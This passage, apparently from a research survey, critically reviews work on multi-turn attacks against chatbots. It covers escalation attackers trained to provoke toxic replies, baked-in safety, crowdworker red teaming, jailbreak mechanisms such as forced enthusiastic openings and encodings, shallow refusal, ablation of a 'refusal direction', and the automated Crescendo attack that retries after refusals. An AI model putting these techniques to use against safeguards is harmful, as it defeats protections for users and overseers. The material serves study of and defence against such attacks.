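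Even then, the effect might come through the attacker, which also reads the history and may become ruder when Gopher does. Keeping the attacker's later messages the same in both versions would show how much of the effect occurs in Gopher alone. Perez and colleagues measured the conversations only without intervening in them, and only with the largest Gopher as the target, so we also don't know whether the prompt would have held up better or worse over eight turns in a smaller model.

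## Did gradual escalation work on DialoGPT and BlenderBot?

In a study presented at the security conference RAID in October 2023, Chen and colleagues trained an attacker to escalate, moving a conversation from harmless messages towards its goal in small steps. The attacker in the Gopher experiment had no such training and worked from a description of a provocative user. Against one version of DialoGPT and two of BlenderBot, the trained attacker got at least one toxic reply in 34% to 67% of conversations. In most of the conversations with toxic replies, however, the chatbot was toxic only in answer to toxic messages, and the experiments can't separate the effect of gradual escalation from that of hostility.

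### A pilot with questions that had failed alone

Chen and colleagues began with a pilot. They took single messages that had failed to provoke a chatbot, combined them into five-turn conversations, and looked for toxic replies. The messages came from ToxicBuddy, an attack Si and colleagues had published the year before.

To build ToxicBuddy, Si and colleagues first sent comments from Reddit and from the politics board of the forum 4chan to two chatbots, the smallest BlenderBot and TwitterBot. TwitterBot is a larger model of the same design, trained on tweets. On the 4chan comments, BlenderBot gave a toxic reply to about 11% of the toxic comments and about 7% of the non-toxic ones. Non-toxic comments still drew more of the toxic replies because there were far more of them. In 5.21% of exchanges, a non-toxic comment drew a toxic reply, and in 3.17%, both were toxic.

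The non-toxic comments that drew toxic replies were mostly about race, gender or politics, and many were questions. Si and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the ones that had worked on TwitterBot, so that it would write similar messages, and collected 3,000 of them. They then sent each message, on its own, to three chatbots not used in the training. The share of messages that were non-toxic and drew a toxic reply was 8.27% for DialoGPT, 6.67% for the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot and 3.27% for a medium-sized BlenderBot. For messages that crowdworkers had written to provoke chatbots, the shares were 1.69%, 3.50% and 2.01%. Training GPT-2 only on the topics that had drawn the most toxic replies raised the rate above 10% for DialoGPT and the large BlenderBot. Si and colleagues left multi-turn conversations to later work.

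For the pilot, Chen and colleagues kept ToxicBuddy messages that had drawn no toxic reply and grouped them into three sets of ten. They made 50 sequences of five randomly chosen messages and sent each sequence to the 345-million-parameter DialoGPT and to BlenderBots of 400 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Some of the conversations turned toxic anyway, but the paper doesn't report how many.

The paper's printed example is the five-question conversation that ended with DialoGPT insulting Jews. It is a single random run, so it can't by itself show that the conversation history had an effect.

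Another reason to doubt that the history produced the insult is that all five questions also appear in Si and colleagues' published examples of ToxicBuddy's output. Si and colleagues put three of them to DialoGPT one at a time, and it gave a hostile answer to each, including an antisemitic answer to the last question in Chen and colleagues' conversation. Both groups used the medium-sized DialoGPT, but Si and colleagues had it search for a high-probability reply, while Chen and colleagues had it choose words partly at random. So the question could draw an antisemitic reply without any history, and it had "failed alone" only in that one random reply to it was mild.

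Chen and colleagues then looked for what set the toxic conversations apart. They computed the average gap in toxicity between a message and its reply, the average change from one turn to the next, and the average toxicity of the messages. Only the first clearly distinguished the two groups, most of all for BlenderBot, where it reached 0.5. The change between turns is the measure that should reveal escalation, and there they found little difference. It is also a blunt measure. If Sᵢ is the toxicity of the message plus that of the reply in turn *i*, the average change over five turns is

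[(S₂ − S₁) + (S₃ − S₂) + (S₄ − S₃) + (S₅ − S₄)] / 4 = (S₅ − S₁) / 4

Only the first and last turns affect the result, so a steady climb looks the same as a sudden jump at the end.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the pilot that messages sent in order of rising toxicity are more likely to draw toxic replies than messages sent in random order. But all 50 sequences were random picks, so the pilot had none ordered by toxicity for comparison. The evidence for the claim has to come from the later experiments.

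### Training a chatbot to escalate

The attacker is itself a DialoGPT model, with 345 million parameters. Chen and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 artificial dialogues, each with five turns, or ten sentences. They assembled the dialogues from short comments in a collection of about 1.8 million that Google's Jigsaw unit had published with human ratings of toxicity.

In the main version, Chen and colleagues divided the comments into ten bands by toxicity, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1.0, and built each dialogue by taking one comment from each band in rising order. Consecutive comments need not be related, except that each is more toxic than the last. DialoGPT learns to predict each comment from the ones before it, so this training pushes it to reply with something more toxic than what came before.

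The attack then runs as follows:

1. Chen and colleagues take an opening sentence from a prepared list and send it to the target.
2. The target replies.
3. The attacker reads the whole conversation and writes the next message.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the conversation has five turns.

The attacker needs only the target's replies, so it could run against a chatbot whose internals are secret. It gets no signal about whether it is succeeding, and it doesn't plan. Chen and colleagues list the lack of feedback as a limitation of their study, along with the modest size of the model they started from.

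The training pattern implies that the attacker will turn hostile. The attacker writes the odd-numbered sentences of the dialogue, so if it followed the pattern exactly, its five messages would have toxicity scores of about 0.05, 0.25, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85, an average of 0.45. The last two would be toxic by Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. Against DialoGPT, its messages actually averaged 0.355.

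### Sorted and unsorted dialogues

Chen and colleagues first tested their attackers on an unmodified DialoGPT of the same size, a setup they call the close-world test. They ran 100 conversations in each setting. The table compares attackers that learned from four kinds of dialogue.

| Dialogues the attacker learned from | Conversations with a toxic reply | Conversations with a toxic reply to a non-toxic message | Average toxicity of the attacker's messages |
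|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences at random | 10% | 7% | 0.087 |
| Non-toxic sentences only | 12% | 8% | 0.356 |
| One sentence from each band, in rising order | 42% | 13% | 0.355 |
| Non-toxic messages and toxic replies, each in rising order | 37% | 13% | 0.186 |

The jump from 10% to 42% is far too large to be chance, but the rise from 7% or 8% to 13% could be, since it amounts to five or six conversations in a hundred. Chen and colleagues repeated a similar comparison with 500 conversations and report that the rates stayed about the same.

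The second column of figures counts only the conversations from the first in which the chatbot gave a toxic reply to a non-toxic message. In the rest, every toxic reply answered a toxic message. That was the case in 29 of the 42 successes for the attacker that learned from rising order. The attacker may also have been hostile earlier in the other 13, because the stricter rate depends only on the message directly before the reply.

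The last row gives the most support to the idea that a mild attack can work. Its messages were on average about half as toxic as the sorted attacker's and drew a toxic reply in nearly as many conversations. But in 24 of the 37 successful attacks, the chatbot was toxic only in reply to toxic messages.

The table gives an average toxicity of 0.356 for messages from the attacker that had seen only non-toxic sentences, which is probably a mistake. That is almost the same as the sorted attacker's 0.355, but the same kind of non-toxic attacker averaged between 0.061 and 0.076 against the other chatbots. The average toxicity of the target's replies is also almost identical in the two rows (0.140 and 0.143), although one attacker succeeded more than three times as often as the other.

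The comparison also can't show that the order of the sentences matters. A dialogue with one sentence from each band is half toxic, while a random sample contains toxic comments in the same proportion as the collection. The attacker trained on the random sample was very mild. The sorted attacker learned from more toxic language as well as from a rising order. To isolate the effect of order, Chen and colleagues would have had to shuffle the same ten sentences within each dialogue and train a second attacker on the result.

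Another of their experiments suggests that the order may not matter much. To compare opening sentences, they trained attackers on unsorted dialogues from a different collection, comments on Wikipedia. With the best set of openers, the unsorted attacker got a toxic reply in 36% of conversations and a toxic reply to a non-toxic message in 14%. The sorted attacker, using the same openers, got 42% and 13%. The change of collection makes the comparison imperfect, but it seems unlikely that sorting accounts for most of the attack's success.

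### Two BlenderBots and a larger DialoGPT

Chen and colleagues then attacked BlenderBot (2.7 billion and 90 million parameters) and DialoGPT (762 million parameters). They compared their attacker with ready-made messages from earlier collections, sent to the chatbot over five turns. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of conversations with any toxic reply, and the second is the percentage with a toxic reply to a non-toxic message.

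| Source of the user's messages | BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | BlenderBot, 90 million | DialoGPT, 762 million | Average toxicity of the messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker trained on non-toxic sentences in rising order | 1 / 0 | 9 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 0.06–0.08 |
| Attacker trained on all bands in rising order | 33 / 8 | 60 / 9 | 41 / 12 | 0.35–0.40 |
| The same attacker with selected openers | 34 / 10 | 67 / 11 | 65 / 12 | 0.46–0.49 |
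| Offensive messages by crowdworkers | 24 / 4 | 76 / 10 | 3 / 6 | 0.56 |
| Crowdworkers' messages from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 10 / 7 | 15 / 4 | 17 / 12 | 0.22 |
| Polite conversations between people | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.05 |

The attack had an effect. Polite conversations almost never led to a toxic reply, and the attacker that learned from all ten bands beat the one that learned only from non-toxic sentences on every chatbot. The same was true on the stricter measure, which counts only toxic replies to non-toxic messages. Across the three chatbots, the attacker that learned from all ten bands drew such a reply in 29 of 300 conversations, compared with 3 of 300 for the other.

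The weaker attacker was also trained on dialogues that rose in toxicity, but those dialogues stopped before reaching the threshold. This is the closest the study comes to testing escalation by harmless steps alone, and the attacker had very little success. The successful attacker went on to send openly hostile messages. With the selected openers, 166 of its 300 conversations contained a toxic reply, and in 133 of those the chatbot was toxic only in response to toxic messages.

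Chen and colleagues write that their attack outperformed all the baselines, but crowdworkers' insults did better on the small BlenderBot (76% against 67%). With 100 conversations each, that difference could be chance, and so could the attack's lead on the large BlenderBot (34% against 24%). The insults came from a collection of single offensive messages and involved no build-up, so the BlenderBots seem to have been about as easy to provoke abruptly as gradually.

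On DialoGPT, by contrast, the insults drew a toxic reply in only 3% of conversations, and the attack did so in 65%. (The 3% can't be right if, as also reported, the insults drew a toxic reply to a non-toxic message in 6% of conversations, but the gap is large whichever figure is wrong.) Escalation may explain the gap. But the attacker also responds to what DialoGPT has just written, which ready-made insults can't do, and it writes in a similar style because it is itself a DialoGPT model. Chen and colleagues didn't include a baseline of unrelated messages in rising order of toxicity, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

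On the stricter measure, the attack had little advantage over the old messages from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Both scored 12% on DialoGPT, and the attack led 10% to 7% on the large BlenderBot, though its messages were more than twice as toxic on average. It was clearly ahead only on the small BlenderBot, 11% to 4%, and that gap was just seven conversations.

Chen and colleagues left ToxicBuddy, the obvious choice, out of their baselines. It drew toxic replies from the medium-sized DialoGPT with 8.27% of its single messages. Chen and colleagues' attack did so with a non-toxic message in 13% of conversations with a model of that size, given up to five chances in each. The two groups generated DialoGPT's replies differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that a whole conversation worked better than one well-chosen question. Chen and colleagues call the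 earlier method less effective in conversation but don't report testing its full list.

### Why the smallest BlenderBot did worst

The 90-million-parameter BlenderBot was the easiest target, and Chen and colleagues suggest that its small size limits the variety of its answers. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Si and colleagues found the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot twice as vulnerable to ToxicBuddy as the medium-sized one. Another difference is that Roller and colleagues trained the 90-million-parameter model on less heavily filtered Reddit data than the larger ones.

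The small BlenderBot also repeated itself. Chen and colleagues measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which rises towards 1 as the sentences in a collection share more phrases. Under the strongest attack, the score for pairs of words was 0.853 in the small BlenderBot's conversations, compared with 0.588 for DialoGPT. The model may have kept repeating a few stock phrases, some of them toxic, in which case the 67% would reflect a small number of faults that the attack triggered often.

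Escalation could have had only a limited effect on either version of BlenderBot, because the model kept just 128 tokens of history. By the fifth turn, the mild opening had usually dropped out, leaving only the hostile part of the exchange. Escalation wasn't needed either, given how well unconnected insults worked on the small version. DialoGPT is therefore a better test of whether gradual escalation had an effect.

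### The 82% claim

Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that existing tools classify as safe 82% of the non-toxic sentences that elicit toxic behaviour in a conversation. By "tools" they mean tests that judge a sentence by the reply it draws. They started 500 conversations between their attacker and the medium-sized DialoGPT, each with a random sentence from Reddit, and found 205 different openers that led to a toxic reply at some point. When they sent DialoGPT each of these openers on its own, without the rest of the conversation, only 37 drew a toxic reply. The other 168, or 82%, would have passed a single-message test.

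The test compares an opener sent by itself with a whole conversation that began with it. In the conversation, the attacker could add four more messages, and its training had pushed it to make them increasingly toxic. A toxic reply at the fourth turn may therefore be DialoGPT's usual answer to the attacker's fourth message, regardless of the opener. To find out, Chen and colleagues would have had to send DialoGPT the message directly before the toxic reply, without the earlier conversation. If DialoGPT then answered harmlessly much more often, that would have shown that the history mattered.

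Each opener also had only one chance to draw a toxic reply when sent alone, but up to five in conversation. DialoGPT chooses its words randomly, so the same sentence can fail once and succeed the next time. Chen and colleagues didn't report how the openers of the conversations that stayed harmless did on their own. If some of those drew a toxic reply when sent alone, then some openers succeeded only alone and others only in conversation.

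The 82% is evidence that a developer who checks only the reply to a first message will miss many conversations that go wrong later. It is much weaker evidence on whether the earlier conversation made DialoGPT more likely to be toxic.

The selected openers may not even have been unusually effective. They came from 500 conversations, of which at least 41% had turned toxic. When Chen and colleagues used the list again with two different attackers, 36% and 42% of conversations turned toxic. If the selection had picked out unusually effective sentences, the second round should have had a higher rate than the first, assuming the attackers were similarly strong. The selected openers did far better than sentences from two other collections, which reached 2% and 10%, but neither collection consisted of Reddit comments, the kind of text DialoGPT was trained on. The selected openers were not compared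 with unselected Reddit sentences.

The openers raised the attack's success rate against the larger DialoGPT from 41% to 65%. Against BlenderBot, they added one percentage point for the large version and seven for the small one, both small enough to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues had collected the openers from conversations with a DialoGPT model, and the openers mostly helped against that family of models.

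### How far to trust the toxicity scores

All of these rates depend on the Perspective API. Si and colleagues compared it with human judgement on 950 messages and replies, which three of the researchers labelled as toxic or not, and found the 92.9% agreement that Chen and colleagues cite. But a majority of the three judged only 53% of the sentences Perspective flagged to be toxic, and Perspective flagged 64% of the sentences the majority considered toxic. Overall agreement can still be high if most sentences are harmless and easy to classify.

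If Perspective wrongly flags even one of the five replies as toxic, the conversation counts as a success for the attacker. Only 0% to 2% of the polite conversations were counted as toxic, so false alarms were rare in ordinary chat, but they may have been more common in hostile conversations that named identity groups. Perspective also misses many toxic sentences, as well as bland agreement with hateful ones. It is unclear whether these errors raise or lower the rates overall, but they make differences of a few points between attacks even less reliable than the sample sizes suggest.

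### A 2023 attack on chatbots from 2019 and 2020

Chen and colleagues posted their paper in July 2023, more than seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first sentence of the abstract mentions ChatGPT, and they cite Microsoft's finding that long sessions could confuse its Bing chatbot as a reason to stop after five turns. But they ran their experiments only on DialoGPT and BlenderBot, neither of which had refusal training, so the study provides no evidence on whether escalation could get a chatbot to do something it had been trained to refuse.

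Chen and colleagues also describe their system as the first attack and evaluation system designed to elicit toxic output over several turns, but Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers had attacked chatbots over seven turns in 2020, and DeepMind's researchers had published thousands of complete, automatically generated attacks on Gopher in February 2022. Chen and colleagues cite the Gopher dialogues in their discussion of related work. Their attacker was new in being trained to escalate. With 345 million parameters, it drew toxic replies in about a third of its conversations with a BlenderBot nearly eight times its size.

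## What did refusal training change for an attacker?

Refusal training teaches a chatbot to decline as well as to imitate conversation. An attacker then has to make declining unlikely before anything else can work. The change was gradual, and an early version appeared in BlenderBot.

### BlenderBot's "baked-in" safety

Xu and colleagues already had a classifier that screened BlenderBot's messages, but it took extra computing power, and anyone who downloaded the model could leave it out. In 2020 they therefore tried to train the classifier's judgement into the chatbot, a method they called "baked-in" safety. It had three steps:

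1. The classifier read every training conversation.
2. Where it flagged either the last message or the reply that the model was supposed to learn, Xu and colleagues replaced that reply with a change of subject. The new reply offered to talk about something else and named a topic picked at random from 1,087 harmless ones.
3. They trained BlenderBot on the rewritten and the ordinary examples together, and adjusted how often the rewritten ones appeared.

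After training, the baked-in version of BlenderBot no longer needed the classifier. When a user made a sexist remark about where women belong, it suggested talking about Piccadilly Circus, while ordinary BlenderBot agreed with the remark. Xu and colleagues also tried a version that gave a fixed, apologetic reply instead of changing the subject, but people found that version less engaging than ordinary BlenderBot.

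The table compares versions of the 2.7-billion-parameter model. The Reddit columns show a classifier's judgements of replies in ordinary Reddit conversations. The last column shows people's judgements on the fixed test of 180 hostile histories.

| Version of BlenderBot | Replies flagged on Reddit | Changes of subject on Reddit | Unsafe replies on the 180 hostile histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.0% | – | 45.0% |
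| Baked-in, added to the finished model | 0.9% | 66.1% | 24.4% |
| The same, with a classifier trained on more data | 1.6% | 53.2% | 21.7% |
| Baked-in from the start of training | 0.1% | 97.2% | 31.7% |
| Ordinary, with the classifier screening messages | – | – | 12.8% |

Baked-in safety helped much less against hostile users than on Reddit. Flagged replies on Reddit fell by more than 90%, while unsafe replies to the hostile histories fell by slightly less than half. The same classifier worked better as a separate filter than as a source of training examples. The test was hard for the baked-in models because 60 of the 180 histories came from conversations in which workers had been attacking two of those models.

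The changes of subject on Reddit suggest a reason for the gap. When Xu and colleagues used a classifier to delete unsafe examples from the Reddit training data, it removed about 30% of the data. Yet the baked-in models changed the subject in 53% to 97% of Reddit conversations, and in only 0.4% or fewer of the friendly conversations between crowdworkers. Some of the excess over 30% comes from how often the rewritten examples appeared in training. But the models may also have learned to change the subject whenever a text looked like Reddit. If so, a crowdworker's hostile message written in the style of friendly chat would be less likely to trigger a change of subject.

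At least one early chatbot did have a form of refusal training. By 2020, a version of BlenderBot had learned from examples to avoid certain conversations, and crowdworkers had attacked it. The ordinary BlenderBots in the later automated attacks had no such training. Baked-in safety applied to offensive language but not to requests for harmful help, and the chatbot never told the user that it was declining.

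### Human attackers against four kinds of assistant

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared how models with and without training from human preferences responded to the same human attack. Between November 2021 and June 2022, their team at Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get an assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Each worker wrote down a plan, kept to one topic and talked to the assistant, usually for one to four turns. After every message the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, so each turn gave the attacker two chances. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

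Ganguli and colleagues also used the workers' choices between replies to train a preference model, which reads a conversation and scores how harmless the assistant's reply is. Two of the four kinds of assistant relied on that score. All four came in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

| Assistant | How it works | Attacks | Harmlessness score as the model grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model reads one example conversation before the user's message | 5,152 | Flat |
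| Prompted | The model reads 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 replies, and the preference model picks the two least harmful | 3,981 | Flat |
| RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) | Training rewards the prompted model for replies that the preference model scores highly | 7,871 | Improves |

The prompted assistant is the most similar to Dialogue-Prompted Gopher. Its prompt gave it no clear protection, since workers succeeded about as often against it as against the plain model. The preference model even scored the 52-billion-parameter plain model as slightly less harmful than the prompted one. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues because earlier tests, including those of Gopher by Rae and colleagues, had found that such prompts reduced toxicity. They suggest that the fixed test sentences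 in those studies were less hostile than a person in conversation. Gopher's good results on single questions are therefore weak evidence about how well its prompt would protect it against a determined user.

Larger RLHF models were harder to attack according to the preference model's score, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any of the assistants. RLHF had trained the models to raise that same score, so the improvement partly shows that the training met its own target. Still, the score tended to agree with the workers' ratings from one attack to the next, and its trend with size remained after a statistical adjustment for differences between workers and between their plans.

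Rejection sampling made models of every size difficult to attack on both measures, although at 52 billion parameters the RLHF model matched it on the harmlessness score. Ganguli and colleagues think rejection sampling worked largely by making the models evasive, as BlenderBot had been when it changed the subject. They had seen before that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help, so they trained the preference model on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

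Gopher offered to help with an angry email, but two printed conversations, one with a rejection-sampling model and one with an RLHF model, show the opposite behavior. Both assistants answered the early questions, then held back or refused as the requests became more harmful. These conversations are selected examples of failures, so they don't show how often this happens.

The crowdworkers also missed some weaknesses. In informal tests, Ganguli and colleagues got the RLHF model to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack that does not appear in the data they released. The trend with model size therefore covers only the methods that the workers thought of.

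### A different failure and a different judge

The workers already sought more than the offensive remarks that earlier attackers had tried to elicit. Ganguli and colleagues mapped the attacks and found that requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language. Among the five most common topics in a sample of 1,000 attacks, those about non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating, succeeded relatively often.

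Later jailbreak research usually counts a model as failing when it gives harmful help. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call whatever a model's safety training taught it to avoid a "restricted behaviour". An attacker takes a request P that the model would refuse and submits an altered version, P′. The attack succeeds if the model's reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P. They sort outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear results, which include replies that miss the point or go off topic.

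Under this definition, a judge has to compare the reply with the request, not just look for offensive language. A polite, well-organised answer to a request for help with a crime would probably get a low score from the Perspective API, even though it gives the attacker exactly what they wanted. A change of subject like BlenderBot's would count as safe in Xu and colleagues' test but as unclear under a literal reading of Wei and colleagues' scheme.

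Harmful help is also harder to assess than an insult. Ganguli and colleagues note that their crowdworkers may have lacked the expertise to tell whether an answer to a technical request was dangerous. Their judges often disagreed even on the simpler question of whether an attack had worked. Agreement on the five-point ratings was 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49, and also leaving out the worker who had made the attack raised it to 0.55. Wei and colleagues avoid part of the problem by not scoring the quality or accuracy of the answers. They report that the answers often seemed informative, but their success rates measure whether the model stopped refusing, not how useful its help would be.

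The obstacle changed along with the goal. For a model with refusal training and a conversation *h*, the chance of harmful help is

p(help | h) = [1 − p(refusal | h)] × p(help | h, no refusal)

If a model refuses a request 99% of the time but would give useful help 80% of the time when it doesn't refuse, an attacker succeeds in 0.8% of tries. If rewording the request lowers the refusal rate to 50%, the attacker succeeds in 40% of tries, although the model is no more able to help than before. That ability depends on what the model knows. Wei and colleagues describe jailbreaks as aiming to bring out unsafe capabilities, not to cause errors. BlenderBot could insult people, but it was a poor source of expert help on any subject, so an attacker had little expertise to extract.

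Refusal training made the first factor matter. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. An attacker who simply asked for such content would usually fail.

### Competing objectives and gaps in training

Wei and colleagues offer two explanations for why an attacker can succeed by asking differently. They call the first "competing objectives". Developers train an assistant to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a message to which a refusal would both disobey the instructions and be an unlikely continuation of the text.

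In one such attack, the user tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text, so the model is likely to go on and answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 no longer gave the restricted answers. In another attack, the user sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. Reversing the rules to encourage apologies produced no restricted behaviour on any request in the set.

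The other explanation is "mismatched generalization". A model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may understand and answer a request in a form that its safety training never included. Wei and colleagues' main example is a request written in an encoding meant for computers, which large models had apparently learned to read from web text. Other unusual forms, such as translations and odd output formats, can have the same effect. The baked-in BlenderBot may have failed in a similar way, if it had learned to change the subject mainly in text that looked like Reddit.

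Wei and colleagues tested their attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 requests from the developers' own red teaming and 317 others written by GPT-4. The attacks succeeded on all 32 and on over 96% of the requests overall. This rate doesn't show how often any single attempt would succeed, and the models are now several generations old. The paper's argument about scale is more lasting. A larger model trained on the same conflicting aims still has the conflict, and it acquires more abilities that safety training may not reach. This is consistent with the improvement that Ganguli and colleagues saw in larger RLHF models, since crowdworkers who rely on ordinary conversation rarely explore those weaknesses.

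Later researchers have kept the two explanations and tried to make them more precise. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a prominent hypothesis, argues that the reasons for particular failures are still poorly understood, and refines the account by looking at which domains of language a model's training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization with combined attacks, since a model may have learned to resist each technique separately but not the combination if its training never included them together. It presents its results as support for mismatched generalization. A long conversation could be another such combination, if safety training contains few examples in which a harmful request follows many harmless turns.

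### Refusal in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared the Gemma and Llama-2 models before and after safety training to see where in a reply refusal takes effect. They found that the training had mostly changed how the models chose their first few tokens.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At position *t* in a reply it is

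D(t) = Σ p(w) × log [ p(w) / q(w) ]

where the sum runs over every possible next token *w*, p is the probability from the model with safety training and q the probability from the model without it, both given the same text so far. If the two models agree about the next token, D(t) is zero. In a model with shallow training, D(t) is large for the first few tokens and small afterwards.

Shallow training therefore mainly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens. If the reply gets past its opening without a refusal, the probabilities of later tokens are close to those of a model that never learned to refuse. This explains why Wei and colleagues' enthusiastic opening worked, and why attacks can work when someone who controls the model's output writes the first words of the reply. A person who can only send messages has to get the model to produce that opening itself.

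Refusal training may stay shallow because a model that writes one token at a time tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the shallowness to this tendency, which it calls autoregressive consistency. Once a reply opens with a refusal, the rest tends to follow, so training has little left to change later in the reply. The same tendency works against safety when a reply opens by agreeing. Early chatbots had it too, as when Gopher kept up its angry character. Refusal training did not remove the tendency, and refusals partly rely on it.

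*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) confirms that ordinary safety training is weakest away from the opening of a reply, but shows that training in stages can strengthen its effect there. The paper measures how strongly training reduces a model's tendency to write each token of an unsafe reply. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction on this measure across three models was 3.3 with standard training from pairs of better and worse replies, and 9.0 with training in stages. The staged models were also better at resisting attacks that supplied the start of the reply. The standard method still had some effect deep into the reply, so "only the first few tokens" is too strong as a general rule.

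*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model assess the conversation before it answers, leading up to a token that commits it to a decision. The effect of the training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades in the reply. The refusal no longer depends on its opening words, but the reply still depends heavily on the decision. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, although training had also made the reply itself somewhat more robust.

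### A refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal in a chat model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token on the way to choosing the next. Their paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that one direction in the space of those numbers largely controlled whether the model refused.

The method takes the average internal state for prompts that the model refuses and subtracts the average for prompts that it answers. The difference is a vector **r**. With **r̂** for the same vector scaled to length 1 and **h** for the internal state at some token, researchers can intervene in two ways:

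- To remove the direction, they replace **h** with **h** − (**r̂** · **h**) **r̂**, which deletes whatever part of **h** points along **r̂** and leaves the rest alone. If **h** were (3, 4) and **r̂** were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4).
- To strengthen it, they add a multiple of **r̂** to **h**.

Without any intervention, the chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing a single direction from the models' activations, at every layer and every token, lowered the refusal rate and produced unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Someone chatting with an assistant can't make these changes, because they require access to the model's internals. But the result suggests that a message might also succeed by leaving little of this direction in the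 model's activations.

The basic effect has held up in newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied the same method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and again found that removing the direction reduced refusal and adding it increased refusal. However, later work contradicts the claim that there is only one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found whole families of directions that can each control refusal and that together form multi-dimensional cones.

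*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reconciles some of this evidence. It computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, though those for safety and content policy resembled each other more than the rest. Yet adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing harmless requests too. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core, while features specific to each category shape how the refusal sounds. Removing a direction still left several components of refusal in place, which is hard to explain if refusal is a single switch.

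How strongly a direction works also depends on the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals that come from a lack of knowledge with those that come from safety training. Adding either direction generally raised the refusal rate, by a lot in Llama models, moderately in Qwen models and less in Gemma models. The direction also affected the reason the model gave for refusing.

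Arditi and colleagues' method can't show whether the refusal direction marks a request as harmful or only leads the model to refuse. According to the summary in *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a signal for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and a signal for refusal at the tokens that follow it, and showed by intervention that the two work separately. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the harmfulness signal remains. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to keep the model from representing a request as harmful.

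The harmfulness signal can grow even while the model complies. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies and read the model's internal state there. That state distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the reply had gone, while the state at the reply's own tokens was far less informative. The method uses this signal to stop a harmful reply at any point. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) reports a similar partial separation between harmfulness and refusal in attacks that span several turns.

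## How do multi-turn jailbreaks of refusal-trained assistants compare with the early attacks?

From 2024 onwards, researchers published multi-turn jailbreaks of refusal-trained assistants. As in the early attacks, many of these escalate gradually, their messages can look harmless, an attacker model may read the conversation and write the next message, and some use the target's own replies against it. The main differences come from refusal training. The attacker now pursues one specified request, checks whether a reply fulfils it, and needs a way to recover when the target refuses.

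### Crescendo

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, introduced the Crescendo attack, which uses a series of harmless requests to get forbidden content. The attacker opens with a general question on a related topic. Each later message asks the model to narrow, expand or rework part of its last reply, in steps so small that no single message needs to state the goal. They compare this to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, where agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. They think the attack works because models follow patterns and pay close attention to recent text, especially their own.

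They first ran the attack by hand on ten tasks and seven models: GPT-4, two Gemini models, Claude 2, Claude 3, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. With at most four attempts per task, they succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and model. All of these models are now several generations old.

They then automated the attack, with GPT-4 writing the messages:

1. The attacker model reads the task, examples of successful attacks, its own earlier messages and summaries of the target's replies. It writes the next message.
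2. The target replies.
3. A judge model checks whether the target refused. If it did, the tool deletes the refused message from the conversation that the target sees. The attacker keeps a record of it and tries something else, up to ten times.
4. If the target didn't refuse, a judge estimates how much of the task the reply accomplishes, and the attacker reads that estimate before it writes again.

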